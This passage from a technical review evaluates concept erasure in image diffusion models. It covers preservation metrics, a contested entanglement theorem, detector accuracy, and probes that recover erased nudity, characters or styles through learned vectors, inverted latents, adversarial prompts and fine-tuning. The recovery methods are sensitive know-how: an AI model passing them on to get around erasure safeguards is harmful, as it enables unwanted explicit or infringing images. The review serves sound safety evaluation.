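The score is the share of images for which the chosen concept is the best match. For "person", the original model scores 0.97. After erasing nudity, ESD scores 0.89, AdvUnlearn 0.36 and STEREO 0.11. STEREO is a fine-tuning method that searches for word vectors able to bring the target back, then suppresses them all together. Some of its images contain a figure so degraded that it is barely recognizable, so a low score can mean either a missing person or a badly drawn one.

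The score agreed well with counts by human annotators (a correlation of 0.905 across targets and methods). Its dependence on CLIP is more worrying. When CLIP is replaced with SigLIP, another image-text model, AdvUnlearn's score for "person" rises from 0.36 to 0.80, the highest of all the models, including the original. Kim and colleagues nevertheless say that the order of the methods is consistent and that AdvUnlearn is still the weakest, which their table contradicts.

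The test is also fairly easy to pass, because a picture of "freshwater" only has to look more like freshwater than like any of 80 common objects. A picture of the sea would probably pass. The researchers' own method, ReCARE, trains on a list of words to protect that includes "person" and "stars", which are also used to test it. Its scores of 0.94 and 0.90 for these words show that it can protect words on its list, but they are weaker evidence of how well it protects companions of the target that the list left out.

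### Selective damage and general damage

Wang and colleagues use two scores that separate damage near the target from damage everywhere. Neighbour preservation compares the erased model with the original on each concept $c'$ in a set $N$ of neighbours:

$$\text{neighbour preservation} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{c'\in N}\frac{\text{accuracy of erased model on } c'}{\text{accuracy of original model on } c'}$$

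Control preservation is the same calculation for unrelated concepts, such as a cactus or a jellyfish. Dividing by the original model's accuracy keeps a method from losing points for concepts the model never drew well. CLIP labels each image by choosing from 65 concepts.

Their results for "horse" include two methods that remove the target about equally well when the prompt names it.

| Score after erasing "horse" | AdvUnlearn | STEREO |
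|---|---|---|
| Images without a horse, direct prompts | 97.5% | 100% |
| Neighbour preservation | 71.4% | 14.7% |
| Control preservation | 100% | 27.0% |
| Control minus neighbour preservation | 28.6 points | 12.3 points |

The removal score can't tell a tester which of these models is still usable. AdvUnlearn damages only the neighbours, while STEREO damages nearly everything.

Suppose a general suite had 95 unrelated concepts and 5 neighbours. AdvUnlearn's average would be about 98.6%, which looks harmless, and STEREO's would be about 26.4%. A broad average therefore reveals general damage but almost completely hides selective damage. The tester needs to see the preservation scores for both unrelated concepts and neighbours, because the gap between them is misleading by itself. STEREO has the smaller gap only because it preserves both groups poorly, and a model that produced only blank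 images would have no gap at all.

The two methods differed more when the prompts gave only context, such as a jockey or a racetrack. Horses then appeared in 23.0% of AdvUnlearn's images and 7.5% of STEREO's, compared with 75.5% of the original model's.

The choice of neighbours complicates even this comparison. The seven neighbours for "horse" are pony, mare, stallion, foal, donkey, zebra and mule, and the first four are horses. A method that removed every horse and left the other three animals untouched would score only 43% on neighbour preservation. AdvUnlearn's 71.4% almost certainly includes some ponies or mares that a stricter developer would count as failed erasure.

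### Do overlapping concepts limit every method?

One remedy is to specify which related concepts the method should protect. When erasing "cat", Amara and colleagues added similar animals, such as the tiger and the panther, to the list of concepts to retain. Images of these animals improved, though distortions remained. However, the more animals the researchers added, the less completely the method erased "cat".

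In September 2026, Wang and colleagues argued that no method can fully avoid this trade-off. They describe each prompt $p$ by a vector $\Phi(p)$, the output of one cross-attention layer partway through denoising, averaged over the picture. The vectors of all prompts whose pictures show a horse form the "horse" region. They slightly enlarge the target concept's region and define the entanglement coefficient $\kappa$ as the fraction of this enlarged region that other concepts' regions also cover.

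Nobody can measure these regions exactly, so the researchers take 50 prompts per concept and count how many of the target's vectors lie close to a neighbour's vector. The resulting scores are 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

They define erasure by $\varepsilon$, a limit on the probability that the erased model draws the target, which has to hold for every possible prompt. They define retention by $\gamma$, a limit on how far erasure moves the vectors of prompts about other concepts, on average. Perfect erasure means $\varepsilon = 0$ and perfect retention means $\gamma = 0$. The theorem is

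$$\gamma \ge \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

Other concepts' vectors have to move further when a method erases the target more thoroughly or when the target overlaps more with those concepts. $L$ limits how quickly the chance of drawing a concept can change as the vector moves.

The proof assumes that this limit holds between the original and the erased model, and that erasure moves every vector in the target's region by some minimum distance. If a prompt used to produce a horse and now almost never does, its vector must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Part of the horse region also belongs to donkeys and zebras, so their vectors must move too. With the researchers' estimate of $L = 0.174$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, horse vectors must move by at least 5.5 units. Multiplying this distance by $\kappa$ gives the minimum average movement for other concepts, 4.4 units, compared with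 1.5 when the target is a castle.

The experiments fit the idea that removing a concept while preserving its neighbours is harder when they overlap more. Averaged over the five targets, none of the 13 methods combined more than 90% removal on direct prompts with more than 80% neighbour preservation. TRUST, which fine-tunes only the neurons most associated with the target, came close with 94.2% removal and 76.4% preservation. When five more targets were added, methods met both thresholds only for castle (SEOT and AdvUnlearn) and snake (ESD), which have the lowest estimated overlap of the ten. On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, ESD's neighbour preservation fell from 90.9% to 85.0% to 77.1% as the overlap rose, though this test covered only three concepts.

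The theorem supports much less than the title *You Can't Have It Both Ways* suggests. It bounds how far vectors move, but a vector can move without making the picture worse. $L$ limits how much the picture can change for a given movement, without guaranteeing any minimum change. So even if every assumption holds, the proof doesn't show that any generated donkey must look less like a donkey.

An extra assumption in the appendix is also hard to believe. It requires a random prompt about another concept to fall in the overlap with a probability of at least $\kappa$. For "horse", about 81% of prompts about everything else, including cactuses and police cars, would have to land in the horse region. The researchers' measurements find no overlap with such unrelated concepts. Restricting the assumption to close neighbours would make it more plausible, but it would then need the share of donkey vectors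 that lie near horses, whereas $\kappa$ measures the share of horse vectors that lie near other animals.

Wang and colleagues say their result covers any erasure method that meets their assumptions, but they tested the smoothness assumption only within the original model. They left SEOT out of one set of measurements because its effect on the chosen layer was too small to measure, yet SEOT removed 98% of castles and kept 98% of neighbour performance. If a method can change the picture while hardly moving these vectors, $L$ must be very large, which makes the lower bound close to zero. A filter that blocks finished images wouldn't move the vectors at all.

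In the strongest-looking experimental result, STEREO's neighbour preservation falls steadily as the estimated overlap rises, from 32.0% for "castle" to 1.8% for "dog". Another explanation for the fall is that some neighbours are examples of the concept being erased. All five neighbours of "dog" are dogs, four of the five for "bear" are bears, four of the seven for "horse" are horses, and one of the five for "cat" is a cat, while the neighbours of "castle" are mostly other kinds of building. The proportion of neighbours that are really the target rises in exactly the same order as the overlap, so STEREO's low score for "dog" may partly mean that it was good at removing dogs.

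The five additional targets help separate these explanations, because nearly all their neighbours are kinds of the target, such as cobras for "snake" and oaks for "tree". The estimated overlap still ranges from 0.37 to 0.83. As overlap rises, neighbour preservation, averaged over four methods, falls as predicted, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%. Without SalUn the order is no longer perfect, and SalUn's figures look unreliable. After "butterfly" was erased, SalUn supposedly kept 94% of its performance on the controls, yet only 0.9% of all neighbour and control images showed the right concept.

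Direct measurements of vector movement have a similar problem. STEREO moved the vectors for neighbours of "cat" about three times as far as those for neighbours of "castle". The theory predicts this from the overlap in the middle of the network, but the researchers measured the movement in a later layer, where the estimated overlap is slightly lower for "cat" (0.36) than for "castle" (0.39).

A better experiment would erase horses and test the model on donkeys and zebras, erase dogs and test it on wolves and foxes, and leave out ponies and labradors. If a method removed more than 90% of the targets, including on indirect prompts, and preserved more than 80% of neighbour performance, the claim of a practical limit would look much weaker. If new methods kept failing on those neighbours, the case for entanglement would be stronger, even without proof that the damage is unavoidable.

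## Tests that go beyond the text prompt

If a model doesn't draw a horse when given the prompt "a photo of a horse", it may have lost the ability to draw horses, or the word "horse" may just no longer trigger that ability. To tell which, a tester has to give the model something other than words, such as part of a picture.

### Two accounts of what erasure does

Lu and colleagues call the two possibilities guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. Under avoidance, erasure interferes with the way the prompt guides the picture, and the ability to draw the target may survive intact. Under removal, erasure lowers the likelihood that the model draws the target at all, with or without a prompt. Bayes' rule is a compact way to see the difference. For a picture $x$ and a prompt $c$,

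$$p(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p(x)\; p(c \mid x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how likely the model is to draw the picture without a prompt, and $p(c \mid x)$ is how well the picture fits the prompt. Avoidance lowers $p(c \mid x)$ for the target's name, while removal lowers $p(x)$ for every picture of the target. Both make the product small, so they look the same on direct prompts.

Tests that bypass the text prompt can help show whether erasure removed a concept or only broke the link between its name and its pictures. When a tester supplies Mickey Mouse's ears and shoes, the model should still finish drawing him if erasure only broke the link, but should fill the gap with something else if erasure removed him.

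The accounts also predict different substitutes. After removal, the prompt still guides the model towards Mickey, but the model can't generate him, so it should consistently produce something similar, perhaps another cartoon mouse. After avoidance, the prompt no longer guides the model towards anything in particular, so the pictures should vary much as they do without a prompt. Lu and colleagues also associate removal with more damage to related concepts.

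### Four kinds of probe

Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with ten objects and three art styles as targets. Two of the methods are new to this report. Gradient ascent directly trains the model to make the target less likely. Task Vector trains a copy to draw the target more often, then shifts the original model's weights in the opposite direction.

The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognized the target. The last column instead gives accuracy on unrelated concepts. The learned word vectors are fitted to example pictures and work as in the 2023 attack on UCE.

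| Method | Target named in prompt | Original model draws first 5 steps | Original model draws first 10 steps | Extra noise | Learned word vector | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
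| Task Vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

On plain prompts the seven methods are almost tied. The other tests pull them far apart.

One kind of probe gives the erased model **visual context**. In the version shown in the table, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model runs the rest. UCE and ESD-x did worst. STEREO still suppressed the concept when the original model ran 5 steps, but not when it ran 10.

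In another version, inpainting, the tester blanks out part of a picture of the target and the erased model fills the hole. The classifier recognized the target in 62% to 69% of these pictures for every method, compared with 78% for the original model. These rates are weak evidence about erasure because the classifier saw the whole picture, including the part the tester supplied. CLIP similarity inside the hole is more useful, and was 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for Task Vector, 24.8 for gradient ascent, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO. Task Vector still produced a recognizable *Starry Night*, although it had resisted learned word vectors.

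A second kind of probe **changes the denoising path** by adding extra noise at each step, so the image can depart from the one that erasure favours. The researchers ran the probe several times and kept the image that best matched the target, so its rates are higher than a user would see in single images. For UCE, the extra noise contributed little, since two standard samplers that add ordinary amounts of noise gave 17% and 18%, against 22% for the probe. The paper also sketches a proof that noise can bring an erased concept back, but the proof assumes that the model retains traces of the concept.

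The final version of the study adds **guidance from an outside classifier**. As Lu and colleagues describe it, a small classifier estimates at each step whether the latent contains the target, and the program nudges the latent to raise that estimate. An online summary of the paper gives detection rates of 46% for UCE, 48% for ESD-x, 30% for Task Vector, 6% for STEREO and 4% for gradient ascent. Adding extra noise raised the rates to 76% for UCE and 20% for STEREO. These figures are second-hand, so they deserve less weight than the ones in the table.

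The last probe examines what the model generates in place of the erased concept as erasure gets stronger. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one consistent replacement, while ESD-x and ESD-u gave more varied images, as the two accounts predict. But the consistency of the replacements is weak evidence about how any single method works. UCE is a very clear case of avoidance because it edits only cross-attention, yet it should give consistent replacements because it steers the erased concept to a chosen substitute. Lu and colleagues accept that avoidance can sometimes produce consistent replacements.

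They conclude that most existing methods work by avoidance. The evidence is strong for UCE and ESD-x, which fail nearly every test, but more mixed for other methods. ESD-u should work by avoidance, yet it filled the hole with less target-like content than gradient ascent did. STEREO appears to remove the concept until the original model runs ten of the generation steps for it. Avoidance and removal are probably better understood as ends of a scale than as separate categories.

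A low rate on these probes could also just mean that the model draws everything badly. The three methods that resist the probes best also do worst on unrelated concepts. But general damage can't fully explain the results for gradient ascent, which still gets 52% of unrelated concepts right and shows the target in no more than about 3% of the images in any column.

### Three kinds of input, two levels of access

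People use more than text prompts with image generators. For example, they fit a word vector to photographs of their own dog so they can generate that dog in new scenes, or they load an existing picture and edit it. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) test erasure on these uses in *M-ErasureBench*. They erased ten everyday classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler. They used the object detector GroundingDINO to check whether each image contained the target, and they call the detection rate the "concept reproduction rate".

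The three inputs are text prompts, learned word vectors (called embeddings) and inverted latents. An inverted latent is starting noise computed from an existing picture so that denoising it produces something like that picture.

Tests that use vectors or latents also differ in the tester's level of access. A tester with white-box access computes the input using the erased model, while one with black-box access computes it using the unerased model as a stand-in, then feeds it to the erased model.

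| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned vector, black-box | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned vector, white-box | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inverted latent with the target named, black-box | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |
| Inverted latent with the target named, white-box | 57.5% | 91.2% | 59.7% |
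| Inverted latent with an empty prompt, black-box | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted latent with an empty prompt, white-box | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

The original model scores 96.1% on ordinary prompts and 95.0% on adversarial ones, which a program has tuned to bring an erased concept back. Receler, which trains against such prompts, has almost the same average on both, about 14.8%. But on adversarial prompts its rate for automobiles rose from 51% to 79%, while its rate for frogs fell from 25% to 11%. The average would therefore not reassure a developer who had used Receler to erase automobiles.

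Learned vectors can work much better when testers have access to the erased model. A vector from the stand-in made Receler produce its targets slightly less often than ordinary prompts did. A vector computed on the erased model itself raised the rate to 56%, and for dogs the rate rose from 2% to 92%. Black-box access can be more effective, though. When the researchers slightly altered the reference pictures before computing the vectors, ESD's black-box rate rose from 41% to 74%, while Receler's rose only to 15%.

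The methods also rank differently depending on the input. ESD is the worst of the three on ordinary prompts but the best on black-box latents with an empty prompt.

Using a less similar stand-in didn't reliably help the erased model either. With latents from Stable Diffusion v1.5 and an empty prompt, the rates were 90% for ESD, 78% for UCE and 90% for Receler. The rates for ESD and Receler were higher than with the matching stand-in, but UCE's fell from 95%, although Weng and colleagues say the rates are consistently higher.

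### Does the probe reveal the concept or supply it?

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, found starting latents from which erased models generate high-quality images of the erased concept. They conclude that information about the concept persists in the model. But the images show only that the latent and the model together contain enough information to draw the concept, and some of that information may have come from the latent.

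The highest rates in M-ErasureBench have a serious problem, which is that they could reflect either a retained concept or a model's skill at turning a latent back into the picture it came from. The inverted latents came from pictures that the original model had generated, and 96.1% of those pictures contained the target. With white-box access and an empty prompt, all three erased models returned the target at rates between 92.9% and 94.9%. An empty prompt also cancels the guidance term, so no word steers the picture. Weng and colleagues say that, even with black-box latents, the results match the reference pictures about as well as a reconstruction would.

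When the target was named, UCE's rate was 91.2% with white-box latents and 34.7% with black-box ones. The same erased model drew the pictures in both tests and only the latent differed, so the latent must account for the 56.5-point gap.

How much information about a concept an input can itself supply depends partly on the input's size. A latent in Stable Diffusion v1.4 consists of 16,384 numbers and describes the layout of a whole picture. A single word vector has 768, and the tester combines it with fresh random noise, so the model has to produce the layout and most of the details itself. A cat generated from a learned vector is therefore better evidence of retained knowledge than one generated from an inverted latent. An essay on LessWrong, *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability*, makes a similar argument about probes, which are programs that read concepts out of a network's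 internal states. It argues that the more a probe can do by itself, the weaker a positive result is as evidence about the network.

Comparing erasure methods partly checks whether a learned vector is supplying the target itself. In Lu and colleagues' tests, learned vectors brought the target back in 71% of images after erasure with UCE, but in 0.6% after gradient ascent. If the vectors alone produced the target, it should have returned after gradient ascent too, unless that method's general damage to the model prevented it. The white-box latents with an empty prompt don't allow this comparison because they gave nearly the same result for every method. A better check would run the same probe on a model known never to have learned the concept, but M-ErasureBench doesn't include that check.

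Even a good learned vector leaves some doubt when the erased concept is similar to others. A model that had lost horses but kept donkeys and zebras might still draw a passable horse if the vector pointed somewhere between them. Whether that means the model has retained the concept of a horse is partly a matter of definition. This is less of a concern for Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, since it is hard to see how a model could assemble that painting from related concepts.

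### Which access matches which use

A developer who only wants to know whether users can get the concept out has little reason to care whether it came from the weights or from the input. If the product can produce pictures of Mickey Mouse, it has failed either way, so the developer needs a test that matches what users can do.

| Use of the erased model | What the user controls | Closest tests |
|---|---|---|
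| Website with a text box | The prompt | Direct, indirect and adversarial prompts |
| Picture editor | The prompt and an uploaded picture | Inpainting and white-box inverted latents |
| Service that accepts users' own word vectors | The prompt and a vector made elsewhere | Black-box learned vectors |
| Download of the weights | Everything | All of them, plus further training |

The white-box latent test applies to a picture editor even if its users never see the weights, because the editor itself may invert an uploaded picture on the erased model, which is exactly what the test does. Similarly, the white-box version of the word-vector test applies to a service that fits word vectors for its customers. However, an editor that only returns the uploaded picture gives the user nothing new. It would be more worrying if the user could get the same character in a new pose or scene, and a detector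 that only reports whether the target is present can't distinguish the two cases.

Weng and colleagues say that white-box access is rarely realistic, which is reasonable for a model on a company's server. But anyone who downloads a model has white-box access and can go further than any test in M-ErasureBench. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) make small changes to the weights of erased models to see whether the concept comes back. If it returns after very little training, the erasure is a practical failure for a downloadable model. This is weaker evidence that the concept was there all along, because the training can also teach the model the concept again.

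Some of these tests also require the original model. Anyone who has Stable Diffusion v1.4 can ask it for the erased concept directly, so erasure protects a downloadable model only if the developer never releases the original. Someone with the original has no reason to run it for ten steps and then pass the half-finished picture to an erased copy, as Lu and colleagues do. Their tests with these pictures are useful for studying how erasure works, but they match few real threats.

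Weng and colleagues propose a defence that also intervenes while the model runs, so it could help a company's picture editor but not a downloadable model. It finds the region of the latent that seems to contain the target, replaces it with noise partway through denoising, and lets the erased model continue. With white-box latents and an empty prompt, this cut the rates to 35% for ESD, 42% for Receler and 54% for UCE. The defence may also spoil some harmless pictures when it picks the wrong region.

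## How a detector decides whether the concept is in the image

Every detection rate in the previous sections depends on an automatic detector that makes mistakes. Missed targets make the erasure look better than it was, and false detections make it look worse. **Sensitivity** is the share of images with the target in which the detector finds it. **Specificity** is the share of images without the target in which the detector reports no target, or 1 minus the false positive rate.

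Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, tested common detectors on images with known labels. Some images came from the detectors' own datasets, some from LAION (the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion), and some from Stable Diffusion, using prompts with and without the target. The table covers the last two groups. Q16 is a classifier that labels a whole image as safe or harmful. CLIP forced choice picks which of two texts fits the image better. The specificities are calculated from the published accuracy figures, which are consistent with test sets split evenly between images with and without the target.

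| Detector | Target | Sensitivity, web images | Sensitivity, generated images | Specificity, web images | Specificity, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Church | 56.2% | 75.8% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | Parachute | 83.5% | 70.2% | 100% | 99.9% |
| NudeNet | Nudity | 51.1% | 56.9% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Q16 | Nudity | 23.3% | 5.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| CLIP forced choice | Nudity | 77.8% | 99.4% | 86.3% | 56.4% |
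| CLIP forced choice | Van Gogh's style | 67.0% | 78.8% | 73.5% | 95.3% |
| CLIP forced choice | Church | 99.9% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| CLIP forced choice | Parachute | 100% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.1% |

### Classifiers with a fixed list of labels

A trained classifier gives an image a probability for each label on a fixed list. ResNet-50 uses the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, and testers normally count only the label with the highest probability. This rule needs no threshold, but it can miss a church if another ImageNet label, such as monastery or bell cote, scores slightly higher. This could partly explain why ResNet-50 missed a quarter of the generated churches but almost never reported a church where there wasn't one. A tester who accepts the target anywhere in the top five labels will miss fewer churches but get more false positives.

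The fixed list of 1,000 labels leaves out characters such as Mickey Mouse. It also has no label for "none of these", so even a badly distorted picture gets one of the 1,000. If erasure turns a parachute into a mass of coloured shapes, the top label might be "umbrella", and the test would count the image as a successful removal.

Styles have no clear boundary, and detecting them requires specially trained classifiers. One common classifier learned to recognize artists by training on WikiArt, a collection of labelled paintings. Liu and colleagues found that it did well on WikiArt but much worse on LAION and on generated images, where it often missed Van Gogh's style but seldom reported it when it was absent.

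*TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new erasure method, describes a related problem with the style classifier from the UnlearnCanvas suite. The suite's "Van Gogh" images differ from his real paintings in colour, brushwork and composition, and the classifier did poorly on images closer to the real paintings. A model could therefore pass the test while still imitating Van Gogh's real style, as long as it stopped producing the suite's version of it.

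### Body parts and nudity

NudeNet takes an image and returns boxes around body parts, each with a label and a confidence score. The tester sets the minimum score and decides which labels count as nudity. Liu and colleagues count exposed breasts (male and female), genitals, buttocks and anuses. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also counts armpits, bellies and feet.

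This choice affects a comparison by Pham and colleagues, who propose an add-on to existing erasure methods that represents the target by many varied contexts instead of its name alone. Their table sorts the body parts that NudeNet found in images generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts.

| Body parts found | Original model | UCE | UCE with the add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armpits, bellies and feet | 381 | 153 | 96 |
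| Breasts, buttocks and genitals | 362 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 743 | 253 | 196 |

The add-on lowers UCE's total by 23%, but the whole reduction comes from armpits, bellies and feet. ESD does improve, with its count of breasts, buttocks and genitals falling from 178 to 98. These figures count body parts, so a single image can contribute several.

Distorted bodies make the counts harder to interpret. After editing with UCE, NudeNet's count of male genitals rose from 7 to 21. The edited model may have drawn more of them, or NudeNet may have mislabelled malformed limbs. Someone would have to look at the images to find out.

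NudeNet has almost perfect specificity on generated images but misses more than 40% of those with nudity. When it flags an image, it is usually right, but a low count is weak evidence that a model has stopped generating nudity. Q16 is much worse. It caught only about one in 17 generated images with nudity, so nearly any model would look safe if Q16 were the only detector.

### Similarity scores and forced choices

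CLIP measures the similarity between an image and a text. To turn this score into a yes or no, the tester has to choose a threshold, and the useful values lie in a narrow range. To train TILDE, George and colleagues use cosine similarities of 0.21 for objects, 0.22 for characters and 0.20 for styles, and penalize only images that score above these thresholds. They don't use the thresholds to score the finished models.

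Their way of choosing a threshold could also be used for a detector. They generate images from harmless prompts with the original model, then typically pick a value that the scores of 90% to 95% of those images fall below. A detector with this threshold would wrongly report the target in 5% to 10% of harmless images, which is more than the detection rate for many erased models. Raising the threshold would reduce these false positives but miss more real targets. Liu and colleagues found that CLIP scores for images with and without the target overlap heavily for both nudity and Van Gogh's style, so no threshold separates them well.

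A forced choice avoids the threshold. The program measures the image's similarity to a text describing the target, $s_A$, and to an alternative text, $s_B$, and reports the target whenever $s_A > s_B$. The result then depends on the alternative. For churches, Liu and colleagues used "bird", which helps explain the nearly perfect scores. Almost any building looks more like a church than like a bird, so "castle" would have been a much harder test.

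The texts for nudity were "nude" and "properly dressed", and CLIP chose "nude" for 44% of the generated images that contained no nudity. The texts for Van Gogh were "with Van Gogh style" and "without Van Gogh style". Both contain his name, so a text encoder that treats a sentence as a bag of words may barely distinguish them.

In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) used an empty text as the alternative. They ran both CLIP and newer classifiers, which Liu and colleagues had trained to replace the older detectors, on the same images from SDXL-Turbo, a model that needs only one to four denoising steps. When the unmodified model ran one step, the classifier labelled 42% of the images as Van Gogh's style and CLIP labelled 89%. With four steps, the figures were 92% and 97%. One-step images are often rougher, and there is no obviously correct label for a rough picture with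 a few swirls in the sky. The 47-point gap at one step shows how much the definition of the style can matter, but it doesn't show which detector was wrong.

### Vision-language models as judges

George and colleagues ask the vision-language model (VLM) Qwen2.5-VL-7B, "Does this image contain [concept]?" They test about 60 concepts with 20 prompts each and eight images per prompt, or about 9,600 images for each model. The concepts include targets, related concepts (such as Impressionism when the target is Van Gogh) and unrelated ones, so the same VLM scores both removal and retention.

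They give three reasons for avoiding classifiers. A classifier can recognize only a fixed list of labels, and UnlearnCanvas's style classifier performed poorly. They also argue that classifiers trained on natural images do worse on generated ones, which can have unnaturally smooth backgrounds and odd lighting.

The results of Liu and colleagues only partly support this last reason. ResNet-50 detected 98% of the parachutes in images from its own dataset, 84% in web images and 70% in generated ones. For churches, the figures were 74%, 56% and 76%, so generated churches were no harder to detect than those in its own dataset.

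Using a VLM as the detector also makes the comparison between methods fairer. TILDE trains a model to lower the CLIP similarity between its images and the target, so the model could learn to lower that score while the target stays recognizable. The VLM, Qwen, is not used in that training.

The VLM still has a threshold, but it is set implicitly by the model and the wording of the question. Suppose an erased model draws a cartoon mouse with large round ears and blue overalls. Asking whether the image contains Mickey Mouse might get a "no", while asking whether it contains a character resembling him might get a "yes". If a tester changes the wording between models, differences in the results may therefore come from the wording.

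Pham and colleagues have the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B grade partial resemblance from 0 to 4. They convert the average to a percentage and call it the "GPT-score", although the judge isn't a GPT model. After erasing Mario, two methods, ACE and AP, produced images with almost the same CLIP image similarity (64.5 and 64.9) but GPT-scores of 0.3% and 12.7%. If the VLM's grades are accurate, CLIP similarity partly reflects features other than the character's identity, such as colours and textures.

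An average grade is also ambiguous. A score of 12.7%, or about 0.5 on the original scale, could mean that half the images got a 1 or that one in eight got a 4, with the rest getting 0 in either case. A copyright holder would probably care much more about the second case.

When Qwen's yes-or-no answers are used to measure removal, a method can also score well by ruining the images. In the TILDE comparison, MACE removed 100% of styles, but Qwen recognized only 3% of the related concepts and 1% of the unrelated ones. In the Pikachu table, ESD-x has perfect removal, zero retention and CLIP scores of exactly 0.0, which almost certainly means the run failed or the images were blank. The paper still includes this perfect removal in ESD-x's average for characters.

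### How well the judges agree with people

There is limited evidence that these judges match human opinion, despite their widespread use. George and colleagues report that Qwen was more accurate than classifiers and agreed with manual inspection, but they don't say how many images they inspected or how often Qwen's answers matched their own.

Xiahou and colleagues also compare classifier results with human perception, but only by inspecting example images themselves, with no user study. They show images that get similar classifier predictions even though the target is more visible in some than in others. Their clearest example is ESD on four-step parachute images. The classifier gave ESD a good score, counting the parachute as gone from 82.8% of the images, but the researchers found the images dense, abstract and cartoonish.

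Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.905 between their CLIP-based score and human counts, which is high but doesn't give the error rates. A detector that always found exactly half of the targets would correlate perfectly with human counts but have a sensitivity of only 50%. Agreement between judges can mislead too, since CLIP and the three VLMs that Saha and colleagues compared could make the same mistakes.

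The percentage of images on which a judge and a person agree is misleading when the target is rare. If 5% of the images contain Mickey Mouse, a judge that always answers "no" will agree with people 95% of the time but miss every image that contains him. A useful study has to report sensitivity and specificity separately.

Even human judgments of style are uncertain. In the ESD study, people gave an artist's own work an average rating of only 3.85 out of 5. A tester would need several people to judge each image, and a rule for resolving disagreements, before calling the detector wrong about a style.

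### Correcting a detection rate

If the tester knows a detector's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true rate from the observed one. Let $p$ be the true share of images with the target, $q$ the share in which the detector reports it, $S_e$ the sensitivity and $S_p$ the specificity. The reports consist of correct detections and false positives:

$$q = p\,S_e + (1-p)(1-S_p)$$

Multiplying out gives $q = p\,(S_e + S_p - 1) + 1 - S_p$, so

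$$p = \frac{q + S_p - 1}{S_e + S_p - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The correction only makes sense when $S_e + S_p$ is greater than 1, meaning the detector reports the target more often when it is present than when it is absent.

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 reports Mickey Mouse in 12% of an erased model's images. The estimate is

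$$p = \frac{0.12 + 0.95 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.07}{0.85} \approx 8.2\%$$

If the detector reports him in 5% of the images, the numerator and the estimate are both zero, because false positives alone would produce that rate. An observed 3% would give a negative estimate, which testers usually replace with zero. The negative estimate could be due to chance, or the specificity could be higher than the tester thought.

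An estimate of zero doesn't prove that the target never appears. With 500 independent images and an observed rate of 5%, the true rate could still be about 2%. At an observed rate of 12%, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 12%. If the tester measured the specificity on only 200 images, that adds nearly as much uncertainty again and widens the interval to about 4% to 13%.

Small errors in the specificity matter a great deal at the low rates that erased models produce. The table keeps the sensitivity at 0.90.

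| Observed rate | Estimate if specificity is 0.93 | Estimate if specificity is 0.95 | Estimate if specificity is 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6.0% | 8.2% | 10.3% |
| 5% | Below zero | 0% | 2.3% |

NudeNet misses so much nudity that the correction instead raises the rate. With its error rates for generated images, an observed 12% becomes about 21%. With CLIP's forced choice for nudity, the same 12% would become minus 57%. A detector with that specificity should flag nudity in 44% of clean images, so a tester who observed only 12% would know that the error rates had been measured on the wrong kind of image.

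Missed targets matter less when the tester compares the erased model with the original. The ESD results for churches were 73.8% before erasure and 54.2% after. Correcting them with Liu and colleagues' figures for generated churches would give about 97% and 72%. The relative reduction is 27% either way because, when there are no false positives, the correction divides both results by the same sensitivity.

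False positives don't cancel this way. Suppose erasure reduces the true rate from 80% to zero. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the observed rate falls from 73% to 5%, so the measured erasure proportion is 93% even though erasure was perfect. An average can be corrected for this, but a search that stops at the first reported target may stop at a false positive.

### Why the error rates can change after erasure

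The correction assumes that the detector makes mistakes at the same rate on the new images as on the ones used to measure its errors. Liu and colleagues found that these rates can differ between web images and generated ones. CLIP's specificity for nudity falls from 86% on web images to 56% on generated ones, while for Van Gogh's style it rises from 73% to 95%. A tester therefore can't assume that error rates measured on web images will hold for generated ones, or predict whether they will rise or fall.

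The generated images in that test also came from the original model. An erased model is likely to produce more borderline cases, such as a church without its crosses, a parachute that is only loose fabric, or a cartoon mouse that closely resembles Mickey. The detector may miss a damaged target more often than an intact one, which would lower its sensitivity. It may also mistake a close substitute for the target, which would lower its specificity.

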